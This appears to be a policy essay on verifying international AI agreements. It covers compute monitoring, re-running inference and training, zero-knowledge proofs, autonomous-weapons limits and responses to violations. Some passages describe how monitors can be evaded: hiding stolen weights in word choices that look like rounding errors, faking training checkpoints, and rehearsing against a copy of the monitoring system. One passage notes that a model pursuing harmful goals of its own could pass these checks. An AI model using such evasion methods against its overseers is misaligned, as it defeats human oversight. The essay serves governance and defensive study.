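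A verifier can also accept differences small enough to be rounding errors and flag larger ones. DiFR, a method published in late 2025, runs the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model and measures how far each token (a word or part of a word) departs from what the copy would have chosen. The copy can process all the tokens at once, which is faster than generating them one at a time. In tests, about 300 tokens were enough to detect almost perfectly when a provider had secretly used a version of the model with its weights rounded to four bits.

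Tolerating rounding errors leaves some room for cheating, since a prover could hide data in word choices that look like those errors. A related method from 2025 limits such cheating by estimating how likely each unexpected word is. On a 30-billion-parameter model, it slowed the theft of weights by this route by a factor of more than 200.

One reader of Cankaya's draft objected that exact repetition would require all of a company's software to behave identically each time, and that any update could prevent this. Cankaya replied that inference software usually gives identical results under fixed conditions, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had designed its V4 model's inference code to do so. The reader accepted the point for inference but not for training. That seems right, but a test on one model with four billion parameters doesn't show what exact re-runs would cost a large company with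 many models.

### Proving a calculation without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover show mathematically that a calculation gave a certain result while keeping its inputs secret. For example, the prover could show that a secret set of weights produced a particular answer. If such proofs took little enough computation, the verifier would not need computers in a sealed room, and Cankaya treats the proofs as a possible replacement.

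Zero-knowledge proofs still take a lot of computation to produce. ZKML, an earlier system, took about an hour on 128 processor cores for a model with 81 million parameters. Its successor zkLLM, from 2024, took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Running the model over that text normally takes less than half a second, so the proof took nearly 2,000 times as long.

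Proving only a sample of answers makes the amount of computation more manageable. One chip could produce about 108 such proofs a day. Cankaya estimates that 100 chips, or 0.05% of a fleet of 200,000, could prove enough answers each day to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.028% of all answers were false. For a model 100 times larger, he assumes that each proof would take ten times as much computation. This follows the trend in zkLLM's tests, but the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, so the amount of computation needed for the largest models is a guess.

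The proofs also use whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals, so zkLLM verifies only a close approximation of the model's calculation. Existing proof systems for language models also reveal the model's architecture, such as its number of layers, which a company might want to keep secret.

In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an essay from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that modern cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. This is true for a single pass of a medium-sized model. But a proof covers only the calculation the prover submits. It can't show the same chips did nothing else, so a verifier would still need taps or sensors.

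### Checking a training run

Checking training by re-running it requires copies of the unfinished model. In a method called proof-of-learning, the developer saves the model's state at regular intervals, along with the data used in between. A verifier starts from one saved copy, repeats the training up to the next, and checks that the result nearly matches that next copy.

Suppose a developer saves 1,000 copies of a model during a 90-day training run on 32,000 H100s. Repeating the training between one copy and the next would take a little over two hours on those chips, or about three days on a verifier's cluster of 1,000 H100s. If the model has a trillion parameters, each copy might take up about 14 terabytes, since it has to include the training software's working data as well as the weights. All 1,000 copies would fill 14,000 terabytes, which is not much storage for a company that can afford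 such a run.

A dishonest developer might fake the saved copies without doing the declared training. Researchers have found ways to do this and proposed further tests in response. One test relies on a model doing unusually well on data it has just seen, so each copy should do better on the latest data it was trained on than on data from later in the run, which it hasn't seen yet. Baker and colleagues still list detecting deliberately misleading code and data as an unsolved problem. The method can show that a declared run is genuine, but a state could pass the tests while hiding a second run on other chips.

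Zero-knowledge proofs of training require even more computation than proofs of inference. Kaizen, a 2024 system, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million parameters. A run of 100,000 such steps would take almost three years to prove. No published work seems to demonstrate either method on a training run near the size of today's largest.

Training also makes taps harder to use. Traffic between chips is far heavier than traffic to and from users, so taps might have to record random samples of it. A training run split between several data centres would also need monitored links between them. Cankaya would begin by verifying inference and rely on tests of finished models until engineers can verify training.

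### What engineers have built

Many of the parts exist, but mostly for other purposes:

| Tool | State of development |
|---|---|
| Network taps | In commercial use at stock exchanges and telephone companies |
| Confidential Computing | On the market, and part of a small pilot for AI safety tests |
| Repeating inference | Tested on individual models |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | Research systems for models of up to 13 billion parameters |
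| Filters that remove hidden signals from network traffic | Built with a programmable switch, but not yet in the fixed circuits a treaty might need |
| A simple device that checks a processor's output before release | Tested in simulation, with a prototype of the checking circuit |
| Memory checks | Early experiments; no demonstration that a tap can tell one server's memory from another's |
| Proofs of training | Tests on small models, with known ways to fake some of them |
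| The complete system of taps and sealed rooms | A proposal |

Nuclear arms control offers a partial precedent for the sealed room. Engineers have built devices that measure the radiation from a warhead but show inspectors only whether it passed, because the full measurements would reveal the warhead's design. These devices always perform the same test, whereas a sealed room for AI would have to run large models and accept new software as the rules change.

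New software would be especially important for rules about how AI is used. Cankaya suggests that AI inspectors could check the sampled answers for forbidden uses by reading them inside the sealed room. Hausenloy and Li built an AI inspector that estimates whether chips are training or running a model from data such as power and memory use. This is a useful start, but an inspector that reads a rival's text must also handle text written to mislead it.

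### The optimism and the unsolved problems

*Verification for International AI Governance* finds that states could probably verify many AI agreements without speculative technical advances, though some would need major investment. Baker and colleagues are also hopeful, and describe a plausible answer to every practical difficulty they identified. But they expect that a state could get around the on-chip and off-chip layers until engineers make substantial progress on many problems, including confirming that a finished chip matches its design, interpreting tapped traffic and building tamper-proof enclosures.

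Both judgements can be correct, since a solution that looks plausible on paper may fail against a capable opponent. Baker and colleagues recommend that engineers build the tools and expert teams try to defeat them before they are widely installed. They found that little or no work was being done on most of the problems in early 2025. The main grants they name for 2024 totalled $4.1 million, about the price of 137 H100s. Interest has grown since then. In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

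Cankaya acknowledges that the draft doesn't settle how to install the taps securely, how to power them or what an investigation would involve, and that it assumes the verifier already knows about every large data centre. Other questions need measurement, such as how much traffic unrelated to AI enters and leaves a data centre.

Readers of the draft raised two further objections. First, a cheat might keep its violations rare enough to resemble ordinary false alarms, and wait for the verifier to start ignoring them. Second, the system deters cheating because a government fears exposure, but a model that pursued harmful goals of its own might not be deterred. Its answers would match exactly when recomputed, and the records would confirm that an approved model had produced them. Safety tests are therefore needed to show whether approving the model was wise.

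David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, rejects the whole idea. Unlike in the Cold War, he said, "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He is nearly right about what governments could install today, since no complete system exists. But his claim goes too far if it is meant to be permanent, because researchers can already check which model produced a given answer, and the taps and hashes for a larger test are available. The rule in the reference case concerns training, though, which is harder to check. An agreement signed soon would have to rely mainly on chip counts, power readings and people, with re-runs added as engineers show that they work.

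## Verifying limits on AI inside weapons

The checks on data centres depend on large, fixed equipment that engineers can surround with taps, sensors and guards. Such checks are much harder to apply to a weapon. The computer that steers a drone and recognises targets may fit in a hand and draw a few tens of watts, about a millionth of the power used by the 45-megawatt training run described earlier. Drones also move, their designs are secret, and their owners expect to lose some over enemy territory.

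The same drone can also be legal or illegal depending on its software. *Verification Is Possible* (2024), by the physicist Jürgen Altmann, explains that one aircraft can attack under remote control or on its own, with only the control program differing. *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), from Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, similarly says that what matters is how someone sets a system up to work, so these weapons are not a class like landmines. Some proposed rules cover things that are even harder for an inspector to see. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the draft text for this year's UN talks, which ended without agreed prohibitions, mentioned limits on the type of target, the area, the time and the number of attacks.

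### The drone on Monday and on Tuesday

Suppose a treaty allows armed drones only if a human orders each attack. An inspector examines a drone whose computer marks possible targets on the operator's screen but doesn't release a missile until it receives a signal from the operator's console. The inspector reads the code, watches a test and reports that the drone complies.

On Tuesday the army installs an update that lets the computer give the signal itself. The drone's weight, camera, antenna and missile are unchanged. Monday's report was correct, but the program it describes is no longer on the drone.

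Lamberth and Scharre point out that updating software is far quicker than building another missile. Ten technicians who needed ten minutes per drone could update 1,000 drones in about 17 hours. More frequent inspections would help only a little, because the army could restore the version inspectors had already seen before each one, or keep the autonomous version on a drive until a war began. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Gubrud and Altmann conclude that proving software has no autonomous option is "virtually impossible", and that armies would find the attempt far too intrusive.

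It may also be unclear whether a human selected the target. When Gubrud and Altmann wrote, American policy relied on a human operator to "select" targets. They ask whether the operator must move a cursor onto the target, or whether saying "go" is enough if only one group of targets is in view. They suggest that a treaty could require one unmistakable action to select a target when there is any ambiguity, and another to attack it.

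### Inspecting only the part that fires

Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, tries to make software inspections smaller. A drone consists of subsystems for navigation, communications, fuel, weapon release and so on. An inspector who only wants to know whether AI can fire the weapon doesn't need to see all of them. The method works as follows:

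1. The parties agree on the functions that humans must control, such as weapon release, and on the subsystems that carry them out.
2. Those subsystems become "verification zones", whose code and hardware the inspector may examine.
3. Everything else is a "quarantine zone" and stays closed. The inspector assumes that it contains AI.
4. The inspector traces where the weapon-release subsystem gets its commands. If they can come from a quarantine zone, the drone fails. If they come only from a human, through parts the inspector can examine, it passes.

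Engineers can keep the zones apart by leaving out any physical connection between them or by adding a checkpoint, a short program that accepts commands only from approved sources. A checkpoint could let a navigation AI send target coordinates but not the command to fire.

This approach requires much less access than reading all the drone's code, and owners could keep their most secret technology out of the zones that inspectors see. But existing weapons are often too interconnected to divide this way, so states would probably have to introduce the zones gradually in new designs. A checkpoint may also slow the system down, and showing outsiders how the system works could help them attack it.

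Tuesday's update is less of a problem if the inspector hashes the code in the verification zone on Monday and checks the hash again later. The army can still update the navigation software freely, because the hash doesn't cover it. A device on the drone could compute the hash regularly and transmit it. But the inspector has to be sure the device is reading the program that controls the weapon, since an army could give it a stored copy of Monday's code while the drone ran something else.

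Mittelsteadt also suggests a sensor that picks up the faint electromagnetic signals computers give off as they work. It would learn the drone's normal patterns and report unfamiliar ones, without reading any code. In research funded by the US military, a similar method detected malware more than 99% of the time, but an owner who knows about the sensor and can practise against it is harder to catch than hidden malware. The signals also change with ageing chips, nearby power lines and radar jamming, which is common on battlefields.

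Lamberth and Scharre see a different danger in continuous monitoring. If an army improved its software just before a conflict, the monitoring alert might convince its rivals that it had broken the treaty. As an alternative, they mention hardware that stores the permitted code in memory nobody can rewrite. An army would then have to replace parts to fix a fault in that code.

An inspector could also skip the code and look for AI chips in or connected to the weapon-release subsystem. This reveals less about the weapon, but Mittelsteadt recommends it only as a first pass because ordinary processors can also run AI, though often more slowly. Those processors may be enough for a small drone, so the check is weakest for cheap weapons that an army could buy in large numbers.

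The most serious gap is that a checkpoint can establish that the order to fire came from the console, but not that a person gave it. The 2025 Oxford study *Verification for International AI Governance* notes that a remote automated system could send the order instead. The rule would still limit where the drone can operate, because the drone would have to stay in contact with that system.

### Sealed records of each attack

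Gubrud and Altmann accept that nobody can certify the drone in advance, and propose checking each attack afterwards. Their plan relies on recorders called "glass boxes", whose hardware and software are open for anyone to examine. One is in the operator's console and another is on the weapon. An attack would leave the following trail:

1. The operator and the responsible commander identify themselves, perhaps with physical keys that the weapon needs in order to work.
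2. The console records what the operator sees, the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands.
3. When the operator orders the attack, the console's glass box computes a hash of the record from just before and during the order, and adds the time.
4. The console sends this code to the weapon's glass box, which separately records when the weapon fired.
5. The army keeps the full recordings. An international organisation collects only the hashes, during inspections or through a secure connection.
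6. Months later, the organisation asks for the recordings of a particular attack. It checks that they match the hashes and that the order came before the shot.

Tuesday's update doesn't affect this method, because the organisation never examines the drone's program. If the drone fires by itself, its glass box records a shot with no earlier order from a registered console.

The organisation could review randomly chosen attacks or investigate suspicious ones. Altmann suggests looking for reactions that seem too fast for a human, or a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could control. Suppose 1% of an army's recorded attacks had no genuine human order. If reviewers could always recognise such a case, checking 300 randomly chosen recordings would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one.

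An army has to accept the recorders, regular inspections of them and the release of selected recordings. Altmann expects the release to be delayed by months, but probably not much more than a year, so that the recordings no longer matter to the fighting. He considers the extra cost negligible because armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks. The Oxford study also concludes that the plan needs no speculative technology. Its greater concern is what human reviewers would learn about the army's operations, people and equipment.

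The records have some of the weaknesses of any self-declaration, since a hash can't show that a recording was genuine when it was made. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove a command came from a particular person. An army could also carry out autonomous attacks with drones it never registered, and those attacks wouldn't appear in any sample of recordings.

Drones that destroy themselves when they hit a target are another difficulty, because their glass boxes are lost with them. Both armies in Ukraine use such drones in large numbers. Altmann proposes that they send their data to the control station before impact, but says researchers still need to work out the rules.

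Even this requires a working radio link. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* explains that autonomous weapons could operate where the signal is lost. An army whose drones keep losing contact because of jamming therefore has a strong reason to let them choose targets, but the sealed record would be incomplete in those same conditions.

Checking afterwards also can't stop a state that has obeyed the rule for years from switching its whole fleet to autonomous attack on the first day of a war. Gubrud and Altmann recognise this risk but argue that the most powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which would be hard to hide. Their argument is good when applied to large swarms, whose drones have to work together, but less reassuring for a drone that merely finishes an attack after losing its signal, since the army could test that function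 on a small range or in a simulator.

In a companion paper, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann propose adding routine inspections of factories and bases and relying on national intelligence to find large secret programmes. They conclude that no state would then find cheating worth the risk. That seems too confident, because nobody has tested the recorders against a determined cheat. Altmann himself calls for a systematic study of how states might deceive them.

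### Limits that are visible from outside

Lamberth and Scharre suggest limiting the machine that carries the software instead of the software itself. If governments feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all armed small drones, including those with a human pilot. Inspectors would check size, weight, range, endurance or payload, which a software update can't change. Cold War treaties used the same approach. The INF Treaty, for example, banned all ground-launched missiles within a certain range, including conventional ones, because a ban on nuclear-armed missiles alone would have been harder to verify.

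The simplest rule of this kind would ban all uncrewed armed vehicles. Altmann says inspectors could look for bomb bays, machine guns or attachment points under the wings, and watch military exercises. He would prefer such a ban but considers it too late, since about 40 countries already have armed drones and won't give them up soon.

A narrower limit would let those countries keep some of their drones, but it would also restrict less. If a treaty banned armed drones under 25 kilograms, larger ones could still select their own targets. Someone can also turn a small civilian drone into a weapon in minutes by attaching a grenade. A limit on numbers can be checked for a few hundred missiles in silos, but it would be hard to check for drones that factories make by the million.

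Governments could also try to cap a weapon's computing power. The Oxford study suggests that a state might show that a device has too little processing power, memory or electricity for full autonomy. The cap would have to fall as software became more efficient, and checking it would mean opening the weapon.

Lamberth and Scharre also suggest regulating behaviour that other countries can see, such as how close an unmanned warship may come to other vessels. Any nearby ship could report a violation. But new software could quickly change the behaviour, and this approach would not work for AI that other countries cannot observe, such as software in a nuclear command centre.

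### Why the Oxford study is more hopeful about data centres

*Verification for International AI Governance* rates the verifiability of rules on AI weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of serious effort. It rates the verifiability of rules on computing in data centres as "no" today and "yes" after five years. By these ratings, rules on weapons are slightly easier to verify today, but five years of effort would improve their verifiability much less.

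Limits on AI inside weapons are hard to verify mainly because of secrecy. Almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it, so a state may reject inspections even if it wants the treaty. A data centre also contains secrets, but it stays in one place, and rivals can build equipment around it that reports only whether its operator is following the rules. A drone, by contrast, can crash where an enemy can recover it and study it indefinitely.

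In the study's least speculative plan for controlling the model inside a weapon, technicians would load an approved model at a facility that both sides trust. The weapon would encrypt the model with a key that exists only in its own hardware, and the technicians would record a fingerprint of the encrypted model. Inspectors could check the fingerprint later, possibly even on wreckage, without being able to read the model. Engineers might develop this within several years, according to the study, but its feasibility is very uncertain. A more drastic version would tie one model permanently to one weapon. This would prevent anyone from swapping the model later, but it would also rule out the updates that armies rely on.

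A chip could also stop working when it detected a violation. But few commanders would accept a weapon that might shut down in combat, and the weapon's owner could study the chip's built-in test to learn how to pass it.

These are mostly engineering problems, but there is also little political demand to solve them. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports that the 2025 US National Security Strategy includes a pledge that America will dominate autonomous weapons. The Oxford study is pessimistic, but it concentrates on technical checks by other states and gives less attention to personnel, procedures and institutions, where its reviewers said the international discussion was heading.

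### Whether an unverifiable ban is worth having

Supporters of a treaty argue that a ban can work even if nobody can check it fully. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets, on weapons whose fragments don't show up on X-rays and on blinding lasers, although none of these has any compliance measures. They would start with a simple promise not to develop or use fully autonomous weapons, which would set a norm and give states time to work out detailed limits. The treaty proposal from the Stop Killer Robots campaign (2020) adds that a ban would influence countries and armed groups outside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross cites the laser ban, which states agreed on before the weapons became widespread, as evidence that early action works.

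The objection to such a ban is that it restrains only those who obey it. Altmann supports a ban but warns that a state that secretly kept autonomous weapons could defeat an honest one, and that fear of this could lead honest states to cheat as well. He quotes a US government commission on AI, which called arms control for these weapons "currently technically unverifiable", though it also recommended looking for ways to verify it. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other nearly always did too.

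Lamberth and Scharre also find that arms control succeeds most often for weapons with little special value. This weakens the comparison with lasers and bullets, because autonomy could be very valuable. Altmann notes that a remote operator adds seconds of delay and perhaps minutes of thought, while a machine can react in a fraction of a second. Against an enemy of similar strength, that difference may determine which side loses its weapons first.

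The ban on cluster munitions is a better test, since armies still consider these weapons useful. A cluster munition scatters small bombs over a wide area, and some remain unexploded until civilians find them. The convention took effect in 2010 and has no inspection body. Uppsala University (2026) counts 111 signatories, not including the United States, Russia or China.

By the end of 2023, members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, about 1.5 million weapons, and no member is known to have used any since the convention took effect. The convention also had some influence outside its membership. Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped production in 2016 and said the political climate made export approvals difficult. When the United States sent cluster shells to Ukraine in 2023, Britain, Canada and Spain publicly distanced themselves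 from the decision. Uppsala University describes this kind of reputational damage as real.

The ban on cluster munitions did not prevent their use in a major war. Russia and Ukraine, which never joined the convention, have both used them openly. Lithuania left the convention in March 2025 because it feared Russia. Withdrawals from the landmine convention followed the same pattern, despite the strong stigma that the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* describes. The sceptics are therefore right that the ban did not restrain the countries that most wanted the weapons. But their claim that it restrains only those who comply is too strong, since it also affected an American company and led allies to put pressure on Washington.

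The comparison is weaker for AI because violations are harder to prove. Unexploded bomblets stay on the ground, where journalists and mine clearers can photograph and identify them. Gubrud and Altmann observe that an independent monitoring group has in effect become the verifier for the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. An autonomous drone leaves the same crater as one with a human operator, so an army could deny that it broke the rule. Because exposure is so much less likely, it would have to do far more damage to the army's reputation to deter a violation.

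Sealed records could provide some of the missing evidence. A state that keeps humans in control could use them to prove it after an accusation, and a state that had promised records but had none would have to explain why. The records would not stop a state that refused to keep them. Altmann suggests governments could begin before any treaty exists by giving hashes of the records to an intermediary they trust.

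## What happens after a violation is found

A state that breaks an agreement may not mind getting caught if nobody does anything about it. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, argued in *After Detection—What?* (1961) that detecting violations is not enough, because a violator may be able to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he had named four possible consequences: a reaction by world opinion, a political reaction by the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go further.

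Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* that Iklé expected little from world opinion because its memory is short. Iklé also doubted that restoring the old military balance would deter anyone, since a cheat who faced nothing worse could think "heads you lose, tails we're even". Measures that leave the cheat worse off deter better, but they also burden the injured country through higher military spending and a faster arms race.

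How to respond to a violation of an AI agreement is still largely an open question. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection, and leave it to others to work out what should trigger a response and what would make that response deter violations.

### From an anomaly to a consequence

Several things have to happen between the first sign of trouble and a penalty. In the reference case, where two states declare their large training runs, the process could look like this:

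| Step | Example | How the process can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | A re-run of a declared job gives a different result | The monitor treats it as routine |
| Explanation | Engineers rule out a faulty chip or a software error | The evidence stays ambiguous |
| Attribution | Investigators trace the job to whoever ordered it | The state blames a company or hackers |
| Finding | The joint secretariat concludes that the job broke the rule | The accused state's members block the conclusion |
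| Decision | The other government chooses a response | It has more important business with the accused |
| Consequence | It carries out the response | Allies don't join in, or the cheat finds a way round |

If the anomaly always appears and each of the five later steps succeeds 80% of the time, the chance of a penalty is 0.8^5, or about 33%.

Politics influences the process well before the decision. A study of verification from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes the assessment of evidence as subjective and inseparable from the surrounding political atmosphere. The accuser also has to convince other governments. According to Roberts, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia but failed to convince many American allies, who became more sceptical of later claims.

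### When cheating pays

Suppose a state gains *G* by cheating if nobody punishes it, and loses *L* if somebody does. Complying brings 0. If the chance of punishment is *p*, cheating is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* on average. Cheating therefore pays when

*p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*)

With *G* = 10 and *L* = 20, the line is at one third. The chance of punishment is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that a detected violation leads to a penalty, so a weak response can undo good detection:

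| Chance that a detected violation is punished | Detection needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 100% | Over 33% |
| 80% | Over 42% |
| 60% | Over 56% |
| 40% | Over 83% |
| 30% | Even 100% is not enough |

In the last row, inspectors always catch the violator, but the chance of punishment is only 30%, so cheating still gains 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1 point on average. Better sensors can't fix this. The chance of punishment needed to deter cheating also rises with the gain from cheating. If a lead in AI were worth 100 points and the penalty stayed at 20, that chance would have to exceed 83%.

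Punishing the innocent weakens deterrence too, since a state that expects punishment anyway has less reason to comply. Lippitz and Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, include such mistakes in their model, which they developed at an American nuclear weapons laboratory. If a wrongly punished state also loses *L*, and this happens with probability *f*, their condition for compliance becomes

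*p* > (*G* + *fL*) / (*G* + *L*)

With the numbers above, a 10% chance of wrongful punishment raises the required *p* from 33% to 40%, and a 50% chance raises it to 67%. An accuser who responds to every anomaly may therefore deter less than one who investigates first.

### Sorting false alarms from violations

Alarms need investigation because even a good check can accuse the innocent. In the earlier example, only 78% of the states that set off an alarm were cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly forceful steps for ambiguous findings. Applied to a re-run that doesn't match, they would work as follows:

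1. The verifier asks for an explanation, preferably through a permanent commission of experts from both sides.
2. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the verifier samples more records, chips and staff at that site. IAEA inspectors do something similar when they measure a plant's whole stock of nuclear material again.
3. The host allows more intrusive checks. The tests may release more information than a yes or no, and eventually people may read the disputed code.
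4. In an extreme case, the verifier demands that the host switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation.
5. If doubt remains, the other parties impose part of a penalty, so that a state can't gain by committing many small, ambiguous violations.

If the host refuses to cooperate, the parties could treat the refusal itself as a violation. To illustrate how much the first three steps could achieve, suppose a monitoring system raises 1,000 alarms in a year, and ten come from real violations. The request for an explanation clears 90% of the innocent alarms but lets a fifth of the real violations through. Each of the next two steps clears 95% of the remaining innocent alarms and misses a tenth of the violations.

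| Stage | Innocent alarms left | Real violations left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alarms | 990 | 10 | 1% |
| After explanations | 99 | 8 | 7% |
| After closer sampling | 5 | 7.2 | 59% |
| After more intrusive checks | 0.25 | 6.5 | 96% |

The accusation is now fairly reliable, but 35% of detected violations go unpunished. If the parties punish all the rest, they must detect just over half of all violations to deter cheating when *G* = 10 and *L* = 20.

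Pauses are expensive, but perhaps less so than they sound. At $2 an hour for each H100, a rental price that Baker and colleagues use, pausing 32,000 chips for a week costs about $11 million, and pausing a million costs about $336 million. A government might accept the first cost to save an agreement, but it would probably refuse the second if the only evidence were one odd reading.

Cankaya's draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, gives a reason to think that investigators don't need to catch every violation. It borrows the term "covert adversary" from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell for an opponent who will cheat only if it expects to stay hidden. Such an opponent has to hide every violation, because the verifier needs to catch only one. If each forbidden job independently has a 5% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one of 50 jobs is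 exposed is 92%.

This advantage shrinks if the cheat can rehearse, and Cankaya points out that a state could secretly test its methods on a copy of the monitoring system. If rehearsal cut the risk of detection to 0.1% per job, the chance of being caught over 50 jobs would be 5%. The cheat may also pass off an exposed job as a malfunction, so Cankaya wants both sides to test the system for typical errors beforehand and agree on an investigation that always concludes there was either a technical fault or deliberate cheating.

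### Responding in time

A penalty that arrives late can still hurt, but it may no longer take away what the cheat gained. The available time differs greatly between nuclear and AI violations:

| Violation | Time needed | What a later response can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Enriching Iran's uranium for one bomb (American estimate, 2024) | One or two weeks, then longer to build the weapon | Others can seize or destroy the uranium, if they can find it |
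| Training run of 10^26 FLOP on 32,000 H100s | 13 weeks | Others can stop the run, but saved copies of the unfinished model remain |
| Training run of 10^24 FLOP on the same chips | 22 hours | They can remove the chips but not reliably the model |
| Copying a trillion-parameter model | Under 15 minutes | Almost nothing |

If the monitor notices the 13-week run after three weeks, investigates for three, waits two for a decision and needs two more for the response to take effect, the run will already have used 77% of its compute. For the 22-hour run, even an unusually fast inspection could be too slow. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives a state 24 hours to open a suspect site, and that period begins only after the treaty's executive council has agreed by consensus to inspect.

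A fast response matters more if the violation makes the violating state stronger. For example, if a new model helps the state withstand sanctions and cuts its loss from 20 to 5, the chance of punishment needed to deter it rises from one third to two thirds.

Negotiators can gain time by keeping states further from a violation. American officials calculated that the limits in the 2015 Iran deal would leave Iran about a year from having enough uranium for a bomb, up from two or three months. Scher and colleagues expect that dismantling AI chips and their factories could put a similar violation a decade or more away. They decided against this because people would lose the benefits of existing AI. Instead, they would let the executive council limit how many new chips members make.

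### The end of the INF Treaty

In the late 2000s, according to American officials, Russia began testing a cruise missile, the 9M729, that fell within the INF Treaty's banned range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Russia fired the missile over a long distance from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some other kinds of missile, and over shorter distances from a mobile one. The treaty's on-site inspections had ended in 2001.

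The United States raised the matter privately in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in July 2014. Russia denied any violation and accused the United States of building missile-defence launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles. The treaty's commission discussed the dispute in 2016 and 2017 but didn't resolve it. After the United States published the missile's name in late 2017, Russia acknowledged that the missile existed but said its range was below 500 kilometres.

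The United States put export restrictions on two Russian companies that December. A year later NATO's foreign ministers backed the accusation. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations under the treaty and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and Russia suspended its own obligations. The treaty ended on 2 August. On 18 August the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned.

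More than five years passed between the first public accusation and the end of the treaty, and Russia kept the missile. The withdrawal was close to the restorative response that Iklé considered weak, since it left both countries free to build such missiles again. It may not have been purely a punishment, because American officials also complained that the treaty bound the United States but not China, which had many missiles in the banned range.

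The dispute over a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia ended better. The 1972 treaty on missile defences required early-warning radars to stand on a country's borders and face outwards, but this one was far inland. American satellites spotted it in 1983. Moscow claimed it was for tracking objects in space until October 1989, when it admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

NIPP's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* compares the Krasnoyarsk case with those of Germany after the First World War, Iraq and North Korea. It considers responses ranging from doing nothing to military action (NIPP, 2021). At Krasnoyarsk, the United States had leverage because the Soviet Union wanted a new treaty on strategic weapons, and it had time because the radar was unfinished. A government would have less leverage and less time if the violation were a finished AI model.

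### Iran and the return of UN sanctions

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers included a way around the Security Council veto. If a participant reported a serious breach, the earlier UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not veto this "snapback" of sanctions.

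| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | Iran agrees to enrich uranium to at most 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it |
| May 2018 | The United States leaves and restores its own sanctions, although the IAEA had reported that Iran was within the limits |
| July 2019 | Iran begins to exceed the limits |
| 2021 | Iran stops applying the Additional Protocol and starts enriching to 60% |
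| 12 June 2025 | The IAEA's board finds Iran in non-compliance with its inspection agreement |
| 13–24 June 2025 | Israel and then the United States bomb Iranian nuclear sites |
| 28 August 2025 | Britain, France and Germany trigger the snapback |
| 27 September 2025 | The UN sanctions return |

The IAEA board waited until 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council, its first such referral in 20 years. Twenty-three of its 35 members voted in favour, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*. By then Iran had been in another war with the United States and Israel for more than six months. Iran's ambassador said the attacks made safe inspections "materially impossible".

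Eight days later, Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to keep a panel of experts monitoring the sanctions for another year, although it received 11 votes (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*). The sanctions themselves remain in force, according to the Greek outlet Enikos. They freeze Iranian assets abroad and restrict arms deals and missile development. Asharq Al-Awsat, an Arabic newspaper, reports that Russia and China regard the snapback as unlawful and say that the resolution behind it expired in October 2025. The automatic procedure thus prevented a veto of the sanctions but couldn't make Russia and China enforce them.

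The American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 also resembles the wrongful punishment in Lippitz and Strait's model, because Iran faced sanctions while it was keeping the deal's limits. It exceeded them a year later. The Trump administration had other objections to the deal, though, including that it didn't cover missiles and that its limits would expire.

The bombing damaged Iran's enrichment plants and made verification much harder. Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which could be enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors have not been able to check this stock since June 2025. An attack on a data centre could create a similar problem for inspectors, because outsiders would not know which models the owner had copied elsewhere.

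### Withdrawal, sanctions and chips

Reciprocal withdrawal is the simplest response to a violation of an AI agreement. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a serious breach of a two-party treaty entitles the other party to suspend or end it. The threat is credible because the injured state needs nobody's permission. But withdrawal only returns both states to unrestricted competition, which a violator with a head start may welcome. A state can also use an alleged breach as a pretext. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Russia alleged American non-compliance when it suspended New START. A smaller step is to withhold a comparable benefit, as the United States did in 2023 when it stopped giving Russia some of the data that New START required.

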